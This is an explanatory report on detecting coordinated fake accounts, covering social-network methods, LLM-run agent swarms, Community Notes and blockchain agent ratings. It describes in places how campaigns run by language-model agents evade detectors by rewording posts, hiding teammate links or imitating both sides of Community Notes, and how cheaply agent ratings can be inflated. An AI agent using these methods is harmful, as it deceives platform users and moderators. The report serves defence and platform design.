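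| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector of shared links also worked perfectly until the campaign stopped including links. An operator with a language model can reword posts, delay them and leave out links with almost no effort. Comparing the meaning of posts was much less affected by these changes, and it worked even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

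The detector was of little practical use here despite an AUC of 0.87. In the quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels, about 32 of 195.

Those errors also varied by group. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared words, wrongly flagged Israeli channels at the highest rate during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. Some of the groups were very small (there were only eight Israeli channels), but the pattern makes sense, because channels that repeat the same news agencies resemble one another, as channels in a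 campaign do.

### Links to trusted accounts

An operator can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but a link to a real user normally requires that user's consent. Yu and colleagues built SybilGuard on this difference. They call a link between a false account and an honest one an attack edge, and they assume that links represent strong trust, such as that between relatives or coworkers.

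In SybilGuard, each account sends a route of fixed length through the network. Every honest member along the way pairs each incoming link with one outgoing link by a fixed rule, so routes that arrive by the same link leave by the same link. A member accepts a newcomer only if their routes cross. Routes from false accounts can reach honest members only through an attack edge, where they merge, and the protocol accepts only a limited number of accounts from each merged route.

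With *g* attack edges and routes of *w* steps, a member will very probably accept no more than *g* × *w* false accounts, however many the attacker creates. In a network of a million members, *w* is about 2,000, so ten attack edges could let in 20,000 false accounts. But these accounts fall into at most ten groups, so a system that counts each group once would give the attacker at most ten votes.

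SybilRank adapts the idea to a company that can see its whole network. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe three steps:

1. Staff check some accounts by hand and give each an equal share of "trust".
2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. This gives the same result as following random walks from the trusted accounts. The process stops after a small number of rounds.
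3. The system divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. Those at the bottom are the most suspicious.

Stopping early is essential. Suppose there are 1,000 real and 1,000 false accounts with ten links each, and only ten links connect the two groups. About 0.1% of the real accounts' trust crosses over in each round, so the false accounts hold only about 1% of the total after ten rounds. After thousands of rounds they would hold half, and the ranking would be useless. The ranking would also be nearly useless after ten rounds if each false account befriended one real user, because 10% of the trust would cross in each round and the false accounts would end up with about 45%.

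Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, tried SybilRank on its friendship data from August 2011. Staff inspected samples and found that almost all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were false, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts they inspected because of user reports were false. Cao and colleagues estimate that finding 180,000 false accounts would take 570 hours with the ranking and 10,300 hours with the reports. Higher up the list, the share of false accounts dropped quickly to about 50% and then 10%, because some false accounts had befriended many real users.

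*Íntegro* (2017) addresses this weakness by predicting which real users are likely to accept a false friend and giving their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank in its own trial at Tuenti. The tenfold gain presumably applies to parts of the list where SybilRank did badly, since 90% precision leaves little room for improvement. New accounts are a separate problem because they have few friends, and Tuenti left very recent ones out of its ranking. *Friend or Faux* (2020) uses the way people respond to a new account's friend requests, and on Facebook's network it reached an AUC above 0.9 after a small number of requests.

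These methods find probable fake accounts but do not show which ones share an operator. The 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts at Tuenti formed many separate clusters, presumably because several attackers were at work. The methods also need mutual friendships, which a review site doesn't have. Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for accounts that cost little to maintain and therefore cannot befriend many real people. That assumption is much weaker today because a language model can keep up a friendly conversation for weeks at low cost.

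### Agents built on the same model

Similar wording and choices were good evidence that accounts shared an operator when strangers rarely wrote or chose alike. Two agents built on the same model often write and choose alike, even if their operators have no connection. They may also be active at the same times. On Moltbook, for example, this may be only because both operators kept the recommended half-hourly schedule.

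Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which one language model wrote for all the channels, each based on a real channel's history. By their measure, the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did. The simulated channels also made more similar choices about what to forward. In the simulation, 3.2% of forwarded messages spread to four or more channels, compared with 1.1% in reality.

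They then added a reworded campaign of the kind that the meaning-based detector had found perfectly in real data. The detector's AUC fell to about 0.6. Catching 80% of the campaign channels in the simulation meant wrongly flagging more than half of the other 120 channels. Part of the decline came from the campaign channels' larger volume of cover posts. Real sites also have human users and agents on many different models, so the effect there should be smaller, at least for now.

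In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examine research on how alike language models write and suggest that some claims go too far. They found that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained after they allowed for this. A platform should therefore compare posts on the same subject before drawing conclusions from their similarity. They also found that prompting reliably makes responses more varied, and an operator uses prompting this way when giving each agent a persona.

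Reading posts more closely will not fully solve the problem of finding accounts that share an operator. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that it is impossible, in general, to tell from reports alone whether they were copied from one source or agree independently, because the same texts can arise either way. Bara also tested a method that groups similar reports and counts each group as one source. Changing how the reports were written changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of true sources changed it by only 0.04, which could have been chance. Bara studied sources of evidence rather than account operators, but a platform that looks only at posts faces much the same difficulty.

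The co-voting baseline can account for shared models. The platform would compare two suspicious accounts with pairs of agents that it knows belong to different operators but use the same model and follow the same topic. If such pairs typically share 18 items, an overlap of 20 is very weak evidence that the two accounts share an operator. The platform will usually have to rely on operators to report which model an agent uses. It can also look for similarities that a shared model would not explain, such as two reviewers who mention the same wrong order number, or who praise a kettle before it goes on sale.

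### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. One operator who gives each agent its own persona is running something close to such a swarm.

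The article points out that detection generally relies on accounts being too similar to be independent, which agents can avoid by varying their slang, profile pictures and posting rhythms. Real grassroots campaigns make detection harder, because thousands of people may suddenly say similar things on the same day, and an attacker could train a swarm to imitate that pattern. The article still recommends continuous monitoring with public audits, mainly to make attacks more expensive, but it gives no detection rates. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that the components of such swarms are already emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

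*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tests how little instruction agents need to coordinate, using a simulated social network of 40 ordinary agents and 10 campaign agents. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. One version gave them only this goal, another also told them who their teammates were, and a third let them discuss and vote on strategy every five rounds. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds, with three repetitions.

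In the simulation, agents that knew their teammates coordinated nearly as much as agents that discussed strategy. As agents learned more about each other, their links became denser, their posts became more alike, and they shared the same content more often. Detectors look for these traces, so an operator has a reason to tell agents as little as possible about each other. The simulation was small and involved no real platform, but it suggests that a campaign whose agents know only the goal would be harder to find.

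### Two counts of puppet accounts on Moltbook

Two studies of Moltbook looked for puppet accounts, which one party secretly coordinates, and got very different results. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of shared control in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found at least one in 66.1% of 174,458 agents.

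The studies looked for different signs, which probably explains much of the gap. *Agents in the Wild* looked for identical posts under different names, activity in the same ten-minute periods, families of similar names, and agents that commented on their own posts. Lu and colleagues looked for very high volume, bursts of posts less than a second apart, near-duplicate text, and groups of more than ten agents posting in one thread within seconds. Bursts alone accounted for 98,504 agents. But a burst shows only that software is posting, as expected on a site for agents, and not that accounts share an operator.

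Lu and colleagues inspected 200 of the flagged accounts by hand and judged that 94% had been flagged correctly. They had no list of known puppets, so they could not measure how many they missed. At least two signs appeared in 37.0% of agents, and three or more appeared in fewer than 0.1%. Even two signs may be only slightly stronger evidence than one, since a program that rapidly repeats a message produces both bursts and duplicates.

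Regular timing is also an unreliable sign of automation. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats evenly spaced posts as a mark of automatic scheduling, but *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 highly active Moltbook agents it examined acted at irregular intervals. Their typical gaps of less than four minutes still left little doubt that software was running them.

### From a match to a decision

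A match should start an investigation. Cao and colleagues concluded that automatic detection produces too many false alarms for a platform to suspend accounts without inspecting them by hand. The following procedure keeps most mistakes small and reversible:

1. **Find a second, independent signal.** If the first match came from votes, the platform could check payments or keys. If each signal wrongly matches 1% of 100,000 innocent accounts and the errors are unrelated, requiring both reduces the number of false matches from 1,000 to about 10.
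2. **Limit the group's influence before banning anyone.** The site can hold back the accounts' votes or count the group as one voter while it investigates.
3. **Record the grounds.** The record should include the signals, the comparison group, the dates and the name of the person who decided. Otherwise nobody can later check whether the baseline was right.
4. **Tell the account holders and let them appeal.** Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, with a process for dealing with false positives. The platform can name the kind of evidence, such as a shared payment card, without revealing the exact threshold.

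For ratings, the platform can sometimes reduce a group's influence without deciding who runs it. If *m* estimates have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as accurate as the average of

*m* / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1))

independent estimates. Bara found a correlation of about 0.72 when the same model repeatedly read the same document. At that level, 32 readings are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A site that wants to know whether a kettle is good could discount similar reviews on this basis, whoever wrote them. It would be unfair to do the same in a vote in which each operator has a right to be counted.

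The first step fails most often for people who share a home or an employer, because their signals are not independent. A couple may share a connection, computer and bank card, and both may review a kettle they bought together. Colleagues share an office network and may all vote for their company's product. These are different people, so a rule against multiple accounts should not apply to them, though a rule on conflicts of interest might.

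Customers of a hosting service are in a similar position. Suppose a service runs 5,000 agents from one block of addresses, and 200 of them belong to a dishonest customer. Matching on addresses flags all 5,000, though 96% belong to other customers. If those customers also use the service's standard model and settings, their agents' similar wording will appear to confirm the match. Telling customers apart requires evidence that varies between them, such as separate payment details or keys.

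Account holders who deny sharing an operator should each be able to appeal separately and choose how to show that they are different parties. Hearing one appeal per operator normally saves time, but in these cases the number of operators is in dispute. Each member of a couple could present a personhood credential, and a hosting service could confirm that two agents belong to different customers without naming them.

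## Protecting community votes and moderation

Many communities count votes or reports to decide which posts to promote or remove and who becomes a moderator. In a simple count, every extra account gives its operator more influence. A platform will always miss some accounts that share an operator, so it needs decision procedures that a few undetected duplicates cannot swing.

### Digg's two-month relaunch

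Digg, where members submit links and vote on them, reopened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed again on 14 March, according to *Digg relaunch fails after two months* (Maruccia, 2026). In a statement explaining the closure, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Digg's chief executive says that spammers arrived within hours because Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and tried both its own tools and outside vendors' products, but could not restore trust in its votes and comments, a trust the statement describes as the foundation of a community platform.

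The statement gives no estimate of how many votes were false. It also cites the difficulty of drawing people away from established sites, so bots were not the only cause. But the two problems probably made each other worse, since 30 false votes can outweigh 20 genuine ones but hardly affect a post with 20,000. Digg has since returned as an aggregator of AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

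### What one more identity adds

| Decision | What one more identity adds | Most suitable defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | One vote, which matters most while a post is new | Weight votes by the account's record | Operators can build up records |
| Flags and reports | Possibly the deciding report, if a fixed number hides a post | Judge the reason and ignore repeats | False reports still take up reviewers' time |
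| Votes on removal | One vote among the few who take part | A random panel | Real members may not respond |
| Notes on misleading posts | A rating whose effect depends on the account's apparent viewpoint | Require agreement between opposing sides | One operator can imitate both sides |
| Elections of moderators | One vote, with effects that last for the whole term | Exclude agents and recent accounts | Operators can age accounts in advance |

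These defences should leave room for real campaigns. X, for example, lets people coordinate their support for a cause but prohibits them from trading likes or poll votes. If someone breaks its rules on multiple accounts, X may ask them to choose one account to keep, and it then suspends the others.

### Weighting votes by record

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review. Each agent has a reputation score, which starts at 0.5 and rises when reviewers accept its contributions or its votes match the final decision. An agent's voting weight combines this score with the trust it has earned from other agents, and stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. New agents have the minimum weight.

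Together, *m* new identities with minimum weight *w* add at most about *m* × *w* to a vote. If *w* is 0.1 and a trusted reviewer has a weight of 1.0, ten new identities equal one trusted reviewer, and 1,000 equal a hundred. The rule makes each false identity ten times weaker, but an operator can offset this by creating ten times as many.

Johnson acknowledges this problem and considers a waiting period only a weak barrier to a patient operator. He therefore recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities and making operators pay to register. The limits in the model rule proposed earlier would also help. Allowing five accounts per operator would cap the combined voting weight of one operator's new agents at 0.5, and allowing one vote per operator would cap it at 0.1.

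The protocol is stricter in one respect than the bound suggests, because new agents may not review anything until they have built up a record. An operator therefore has to get its agents promoted before they can review, and the minimum weight no longer applies to them after that. Johnson argues that promotion takes a lot of effort because each agent has to make contributions that honest reviewers accept. A good language model can do that easily, and it can raise its score further by voting with the majority in easy cases.

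Johnson tested parts of the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents of seven kinds, such as honest, lazy and malicious ones. The table shows the share of accepted items that were good:

| Honest agents | Full protocol | Simple majority vote | Protocol without hidden votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 82.6% | 79.1% | 74.4% |
| 25% | 80.7% | 74.0% | 72.1% |

In the simulation, hiding votes until the deadline made the largest difference. However, a tenth of the agents copied the voter with the highest reputation, so hiding the votes was bound to help. It would do less against an operator who controls several accounts and can decide their votes beforehand. The simulation also had a fixed population, so it did not test what happens when 1,000 new identities arrive.

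### Reports and objections

Some sites automatically hide a post after a certain number of reports. If the number is five, an operator with five accounts can hide a post that 10,000 people like, then use the same accounts to hide others. It is safer to treat the first report as a request for review and ignore identical reports after it.

Johnson's protocol similarly accepts a new contribution if no established agent objects within a set time, for example three hours. An objection must include a reason from a fixed list, and it leads to a vote. Illegal content and leaked personal data need a faster response, so a designated reviewer can hide them at once and leave the full review for later. A reporter whose urgent report turns out to be unfounded loses reputation.

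An attacker can still waste reviewers' time. If each objection leads to a vote by five people who spend ten minutes each, 1,000 objections to different items take up 833 hours. Johnson limits how many disputes each agent may file against accepted items within a given period. That limit should also apply to each operator, since an operator with 1,000 accounts could otherwise file 1,000 times as many disputes. Losing reputation is also a weak penalty for an operator who was going to abandon the account anyway.

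### Panels and elections

Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, including 500 false accounts run by one operator. If 60 real members normally vote on whether to remove a post, the operator can win every open vote with 61 accounts. If the forum instead picks 15 members at random to vote, it will pick fewer than one false account on average, and the operator's chance of getting a majority is about two in ten million.

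That calculation assumes that everyone the forum picks takes part, but some real members may not respond, while the false accounts always will. If only 10% of real members respond, the panel in effect comes from 950 real members and 500 false accounts, and the operator's chance of a majority rises to about 10%. A panel of 51 would reduce it to about 1% but take up more people's time. A forum that uses panels should therefore track response rates and ask each member to serve only occasionally.

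Moderator elections need more protection than votes on single posts, because a dishonest moderator can remove posts and reinstate banned accounts for months. A forum can limit voting to accounts that were active before it announced the election. This excludes accounts created for the election, but not extra accounts that an operator set up and used earlier. Elections are also rare enough that asking voters for a personhood credential may be worth the inconvenience.

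### How Community Notes scores a note

X's Community Notes lets volunteers write short notes on posts that may be misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if it has support from people who usually disagree with each other. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of the algorithm, which predicts each rating as follows:

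predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The other terms are:

- *μ*: the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful, about 0.17;
- *i*ᵤ: how lenient this rater is;
- *i*ₙ: the note's score, meaning the support that viewpoint and leniency do not explain;
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ: the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation.

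The algorithm sets these values by looking for the combination that best reproduces all the ratings on the platform, with a penalty for large values. A note needs a score above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and that the penalty is five times as high for the score as for the viewpoint. The algorithm therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can.

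As an example, suppose that side A's raters are at −0.5 on the scale and side B's at +0.5, and that all of them are of average leniency. With those positions fixed, the formula gives these scores:

| Ratings of the note | Share "helpful" | Score | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A say helpful, 100 from B say not helpful | 50% | 0.29 | No |
| 900 from A say helpful, 100 from B say not helpful | 90% | 0.32 | No |
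| 1,000 from A say helpful, nobody from B rates it | 100% | 0.35 | No |
| 50 from A and 50 from B say helpful | 100% | 0.72 | Yes |

A simple majority vote would have approved the second and third notes. With this algorithm, the 800 extra supporters from side A raise the score by only 0.03, because it attributes most of their support to their viewpoint.

### Imitating both sides

The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint entirely from earlier ratings. An operator can therefore make some accounts look as if they belong to side A and others as if they belong to side B, and then have all of them support the same note. Selvam and colleagues studied this in a simulation based on X's public data, which contained 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They first confirmed that 100 simulated accounts could acquire viewpoints across most of the scale. They then calculated how many recent notes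 fewer than ten such ratings could push above 0.40:

| Notes with a score | Share that fewer than ten ratings could push above 0.40 |
|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2–31.6% |

The higher figures assume that the operator's accounts can reach viewpoints as extreme as any found among real raters. The figures for the lower half measure the danger better than the last row, which includes notes just under the threshold, some of which may deserve to appear. The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because it changes how much of the existing support the algorithm attributes to viewpoint.

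Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30.50: $30 a month for ten accounts with verified phone numbers, and 50 cents for the time someone spends on ten ratings. The cost of the attack therefore depends almost entirely on the price of an identity.

X already required at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but accounts that imitate both sides meet this condition automatically. Its search for accounts that often rate the same notes is more useful, because it makes operators who reuse accounts easier to detect. X now also recalculates each note's score using only ratings from contributors it asked to rate, and does not show the note if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an operator would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost around $3,000 for one note.

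Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes, but X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results. The calculation left out most of X's safeguards and the public's reaction. A note that appears under a popular post attracts more ratings, which may cause it to be removed again.

### Voting notes down

Coordinated accounts can also lower the score of a note that X already shows. The new check seems to offer little protection against this, because it can stop a note from appearing but does not restore one that a group has voted down.

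Truong and colleagues studied suppression on a larger scale by running X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately rated good notes as unhelpful. When these bad raters made up about 20% of all raters and targeted only notes with one political leaning, the algorithm published none of the good notes they targeted. Notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

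The algorithm is supposed to remove raters who disagree too often with the final decisions. This worked when there were few bad raters, but a large enough group of them changes the decisions themselves, so its members appear reliable.

These percentages and the ten ratings in the other study describe different attacks. Selvam and colleagues asked what it takes to change one chosen note, whereas Truong and colleagues simulated the suppression of an entire category. About 1.15 million accounts had rated notes on X by June 2025, and 5% of that is roughly 58,000. At $3 each, that many accounts would cost about $170,000 a month, which a government could afford but most sellers or trolls could not. An attack on that scale might also show up as a sudden drop in published notes from one side, but X would need another way to classify the notes, because the algorithm becomes worse at identifying a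 note's side during such an attack.

Stricter safeguards would further delay notes that are already slow to appear. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of proposed notes up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, argue that the features that make people trust the system also make it slow and limit its effect on polarising topics. Someone who wants to protect a false post may only need to delay the note by a day, since most readers will have seen the post by then.

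### AI note writers

X lets AI agents write Community Notes but leaves the rating to people. Under X's rules for developers, an enrolled agent can search for eligible posts and propose notes through an API. X marks these notes as AI-written, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. Selvam and colleagues point out that no system of this kind has a public API for ratings.

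The official programme is small. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined data from September 2025 to March 2026 and found 27 enrolled AI accounts, 24 of them active. Human raters have caught some of their mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found that raters kept a proposed note calling Donald Trump a "private citizen" from appearing. It also found that some bots operate outside the official API. One wrote more than 50,000 notes in a year, about 140 a day, mostly to warn people about deceptive websites.

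The division of labour works only if people have time to rate what the agents write. Selvam and colleagues found that notes with many ratings are harder to manipulate. If agents propose far more notes but the number of human raters stays the same, each note will get fewer ratings, and a small group of false accounts will have more influence. An operator could also openly enrol one agent as a writer and use hidden accounts to rate its notes. The label on the notes would not reveal these accounts, so X should compare the accounts that support each AI writer.

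### Should agents vote?

There are good reasons to let agents vote on some questions. An agent can read every source behind a disputed claim, while many human voters will read only the headline. Agents are also available at all hours, so a small forum could deal with spam in minutes. Some people have no time to follow a community's debates and might rather have an agent vote according to their views than have no say. And on a site like Moltbook, where agents do the posting, excluding them would leave few voters.

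The main argument against letting agents vote is that, unlike people, they don't have to live with the result. A member who votes for a bad rule will have to follow it, and a member who elects a bad moderator may lose posts or an account. Johnson points out that many agents will not even remember an earlier penalty. Agents built on the same model also don't judge independently, and an operator can change all its agents' votes at once by editing an instruction.

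Whether a community lets agents vote should depend on what the vote is meant to measure. Agents can help check whether a link is broken or a quotation is accurate, though their evidence is more useful than a count of their votes. Community Notes ratings measure whether people with different views find a note helpful, and an agent cannot supply that information by predicting what people would say. Votes on rules and moderators express the consent of the members, so agents should not take part in them where the members are people.

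An agent can still contribute to those decisions by summarising the debate, checking claims or arguing openly for a position. A person may also use an agent to cast a vote, for example because a disability makes the website hard to operate. If the person chooses how to vote and approves the action, the vote is theirs, and the site should count it like any other.

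## Protecting ratings in markets for agents

Community votes show what members want, but ratings in a market are supposed to predict whether the next customer will get good service. They also affect who gets paid. Suppose Basket's shopping agent needs a translation service, finds 40 agents that offer it and picks the one with the best score. If an operator can buy ratings for less than the extra business is worth, it has a reason to buy them.

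### A public registry of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard for listing and rating agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The first draft was published in August 2025, and the system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and, optionally, a link to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner holds the number in a wallet, an account controlled with a private key, and can transfer it, so a record can pass to a new owner with the agent. A second registry stores ratings. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched it on the main networks by May 2026.

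*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the system works in practice. It covers every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May 2026, and counts 173,473 registered agents and about 155,300 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
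| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers (wallets) | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The share of useful agents may be lower, because a listed service may not work. Of the agents registered on Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, as did 37% of those on Base.

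On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had registry entries with no link to a file, so the registry did not show what the reviewers were rating.

### The rule against rating oneself

The registry rejects ratings from the wallet of the agent's owner or any operator the owner has authorised. Any other wallet may rate the agent, even one that has never used it. An owner can therefore get around the rule by creating a new wallet, sending it a few cents for transaction fees and submitting the rating from there.

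Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent or gave it a task, but 98.7% to 100% of ratings, depending on the chain, had no such proof. Xiong and colleagues also found that about 94% of reviewers on Base had never paid anyone through x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for an online service when requesting it.

An earlier, stricter draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Authorisation would have blocked false complaints from a rival's wallets, but an operator could have authorised only its own wallets and left out unhappy customers. The draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks would remain possible.

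The version that went live dropped both requirements. A rating can now be almost any positive or negative number, with a free-text tag for what it measures. Some reviewers enter a score out of 5, others a score out of 100, and others an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average of whichever ratings the caller selects. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

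### How many top ratings lift an average

Software that reads the registry can prevent this attack by treating any rating above 100 as 100 and any below 0 as 0. An attacker then needs several false ratings, and a short calculation gives the number. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and the attacker adds *k* ratings at the maximum value *v*. The new mean is

(*nm* + *kv*) / (*n* + *k*)

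For this to reach a target *t*, *nm* + *kv* must be at least *nt* + *kt*. Collecting the terms with *k* on one side gives

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*), rounded up

With ten ratings, a mean of 70, a target of 90 and a maximum of 100, *k* is 10 × 20 / 10 = 20. The 30 ratings then total 2,700 and average 90.

At the median prices in the table, those 20 ratings cost about 5 cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum. The attacker needs only one wallet, because the registry lets a wallet rate the same agent repeatedly. One wallet on Base did so 1,181 times. Counting only one rating per wallet would require the attacker to create and fund 19 more wallets, which also costs little.

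Most agents are easier to promote than the one in this example because they have very few ratings. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needed one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. A longer record increases the number of false ratings needed only in proportion to its length. If the agent in the example had 1,000 honest ratings instead of ten, the attacker would need 2,000 false ones, costing $5.40 on Base.

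Lowering a competitor's mean rating can take fewer ratings than raising one's own. If an agent has ten ratings with a mean of 90, three zeros lower the mean to 69. Raising the mean of ten ratings from 70 to 90 takes 20 scores of 100, because each score is only 10 points above the target, whereas a zero is 70 points below a target of 70.

Xiong and colleagues estimated how much money agents on Base had received through x402. Among agents with payments they could clearly attribute, the median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating. An agent's revenue is not an attacker's profit, but even a tenth of that median would pay for about 26 ratings.

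### What a median changes

The study recommends replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores the highest and lowest ratings. A median, the middle value of the sorted ratings, prevents a single extreme rating from determining the result. The median offers much less protection against an operator with many wallets. The following table assumes ten honest ratings of exactly 70 and a maximum of 100.

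| Target score | False ratings needed with a mean | False ratings needed with a median |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 | 10 |
| 80 | 5 | 10 |
| 90 | 20 | 11 |
| 95 | 50 | 11 |

With 10 false ratings, the two middle values are 70 and 100, so the median is 85. With 11, it is 100. The median makes small changes harder, but an attacker who outnumbers the honest reviewers controls the score completely.

When honest reviewers disagree, a false rating can move the median more than the mean. Suppose five customers give an agent 50 and five give it 90. Both the mean and the median are 70. One false rating of 100 raises the mean to 73 but the median to 90. Markets often produce split ratings like these, for example when a translation agent is good at French and poor at Japanese.

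Using a median also doesn't prevent false ratings from being submitted. On average, a rated agent had two ratings on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BNB Smart Chain, so a handful of wallets would usually be a majority. A market therefore has to limit how many ratings one party can contribute, whichever average it uses.

### Does a common funder mean a common operator?

Xiong and colleagues estimated how many reviewers belonged to coordinated groups by tracing the first funds each reviewer's wallet received. A new wallet normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and the ledger records who sent it. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, the test puts B and C in one group under A. It also connects wallets on different chains if the same address funded them. It ignores money from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because many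 unrelated people may use the same one.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the other affected agents' scores | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged ratings would leave most rated agents without any score. However, the test used to flag them detects common funding, which does not prove common control.

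Cryptocurrency exchanges are the clearest problem. Customers who withdraw money from an exchange often receive it from the same few wallets. These are usually ordinary wallets, so excluding smart contracts does not remove them, and the study describes no other step that would. If a fifth of 3,000 honest reviewers first funded their wallets from one exchange address, the test would flag all 600.

Platforms that register agents for their users could cause the same error. On Base, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If a platform like this also sent each user a few cents for fees, all its users would look like one operator.

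In some cases, the flagged reviewers' behaviour makes common control much more likely. On Ethereum, nine wallets with the same funder gave 90 ratings to only three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Of those ratings, 73% were exactly 70, and the wallets posted 6,295 in their busiest 24 hours.

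The funding test also misses some cases, including the most regular group of wallets. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions. The test excludes smart contracts, so it would not have connected these wallets. The researchers found the operator by tracing the transactions behind the contract.

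Even if one party controlled the flagged wallets, their ratings were not necessarily dishonest. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings tended to lower scores, whereas self-promotion would raise them. Many ratings on Base carry tags such as "trustscore" and "contractrisk", so some flagged wallets may belong to automated services that assess large numbers of agents. A market should count such a service only once, but its assessment could still be useful. The ratings on Ethereum are more consistent with deliberate promotion. Among agents there that listed a service and had some unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 15.9 points.

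Some flagged reviewers may also have been real customers. Of the 770 ratings on Base that cited a payment, the test flagged 713. The researchers traced 668 of the cited payments to a shared escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until a job is done, so at least 600 flagged ratings must refer to real payments. An operator can hire its own agent through an escrow, so these payments don't prove that the reviewers were real customers, but they are a reason to check flagged ratings before deleting them.

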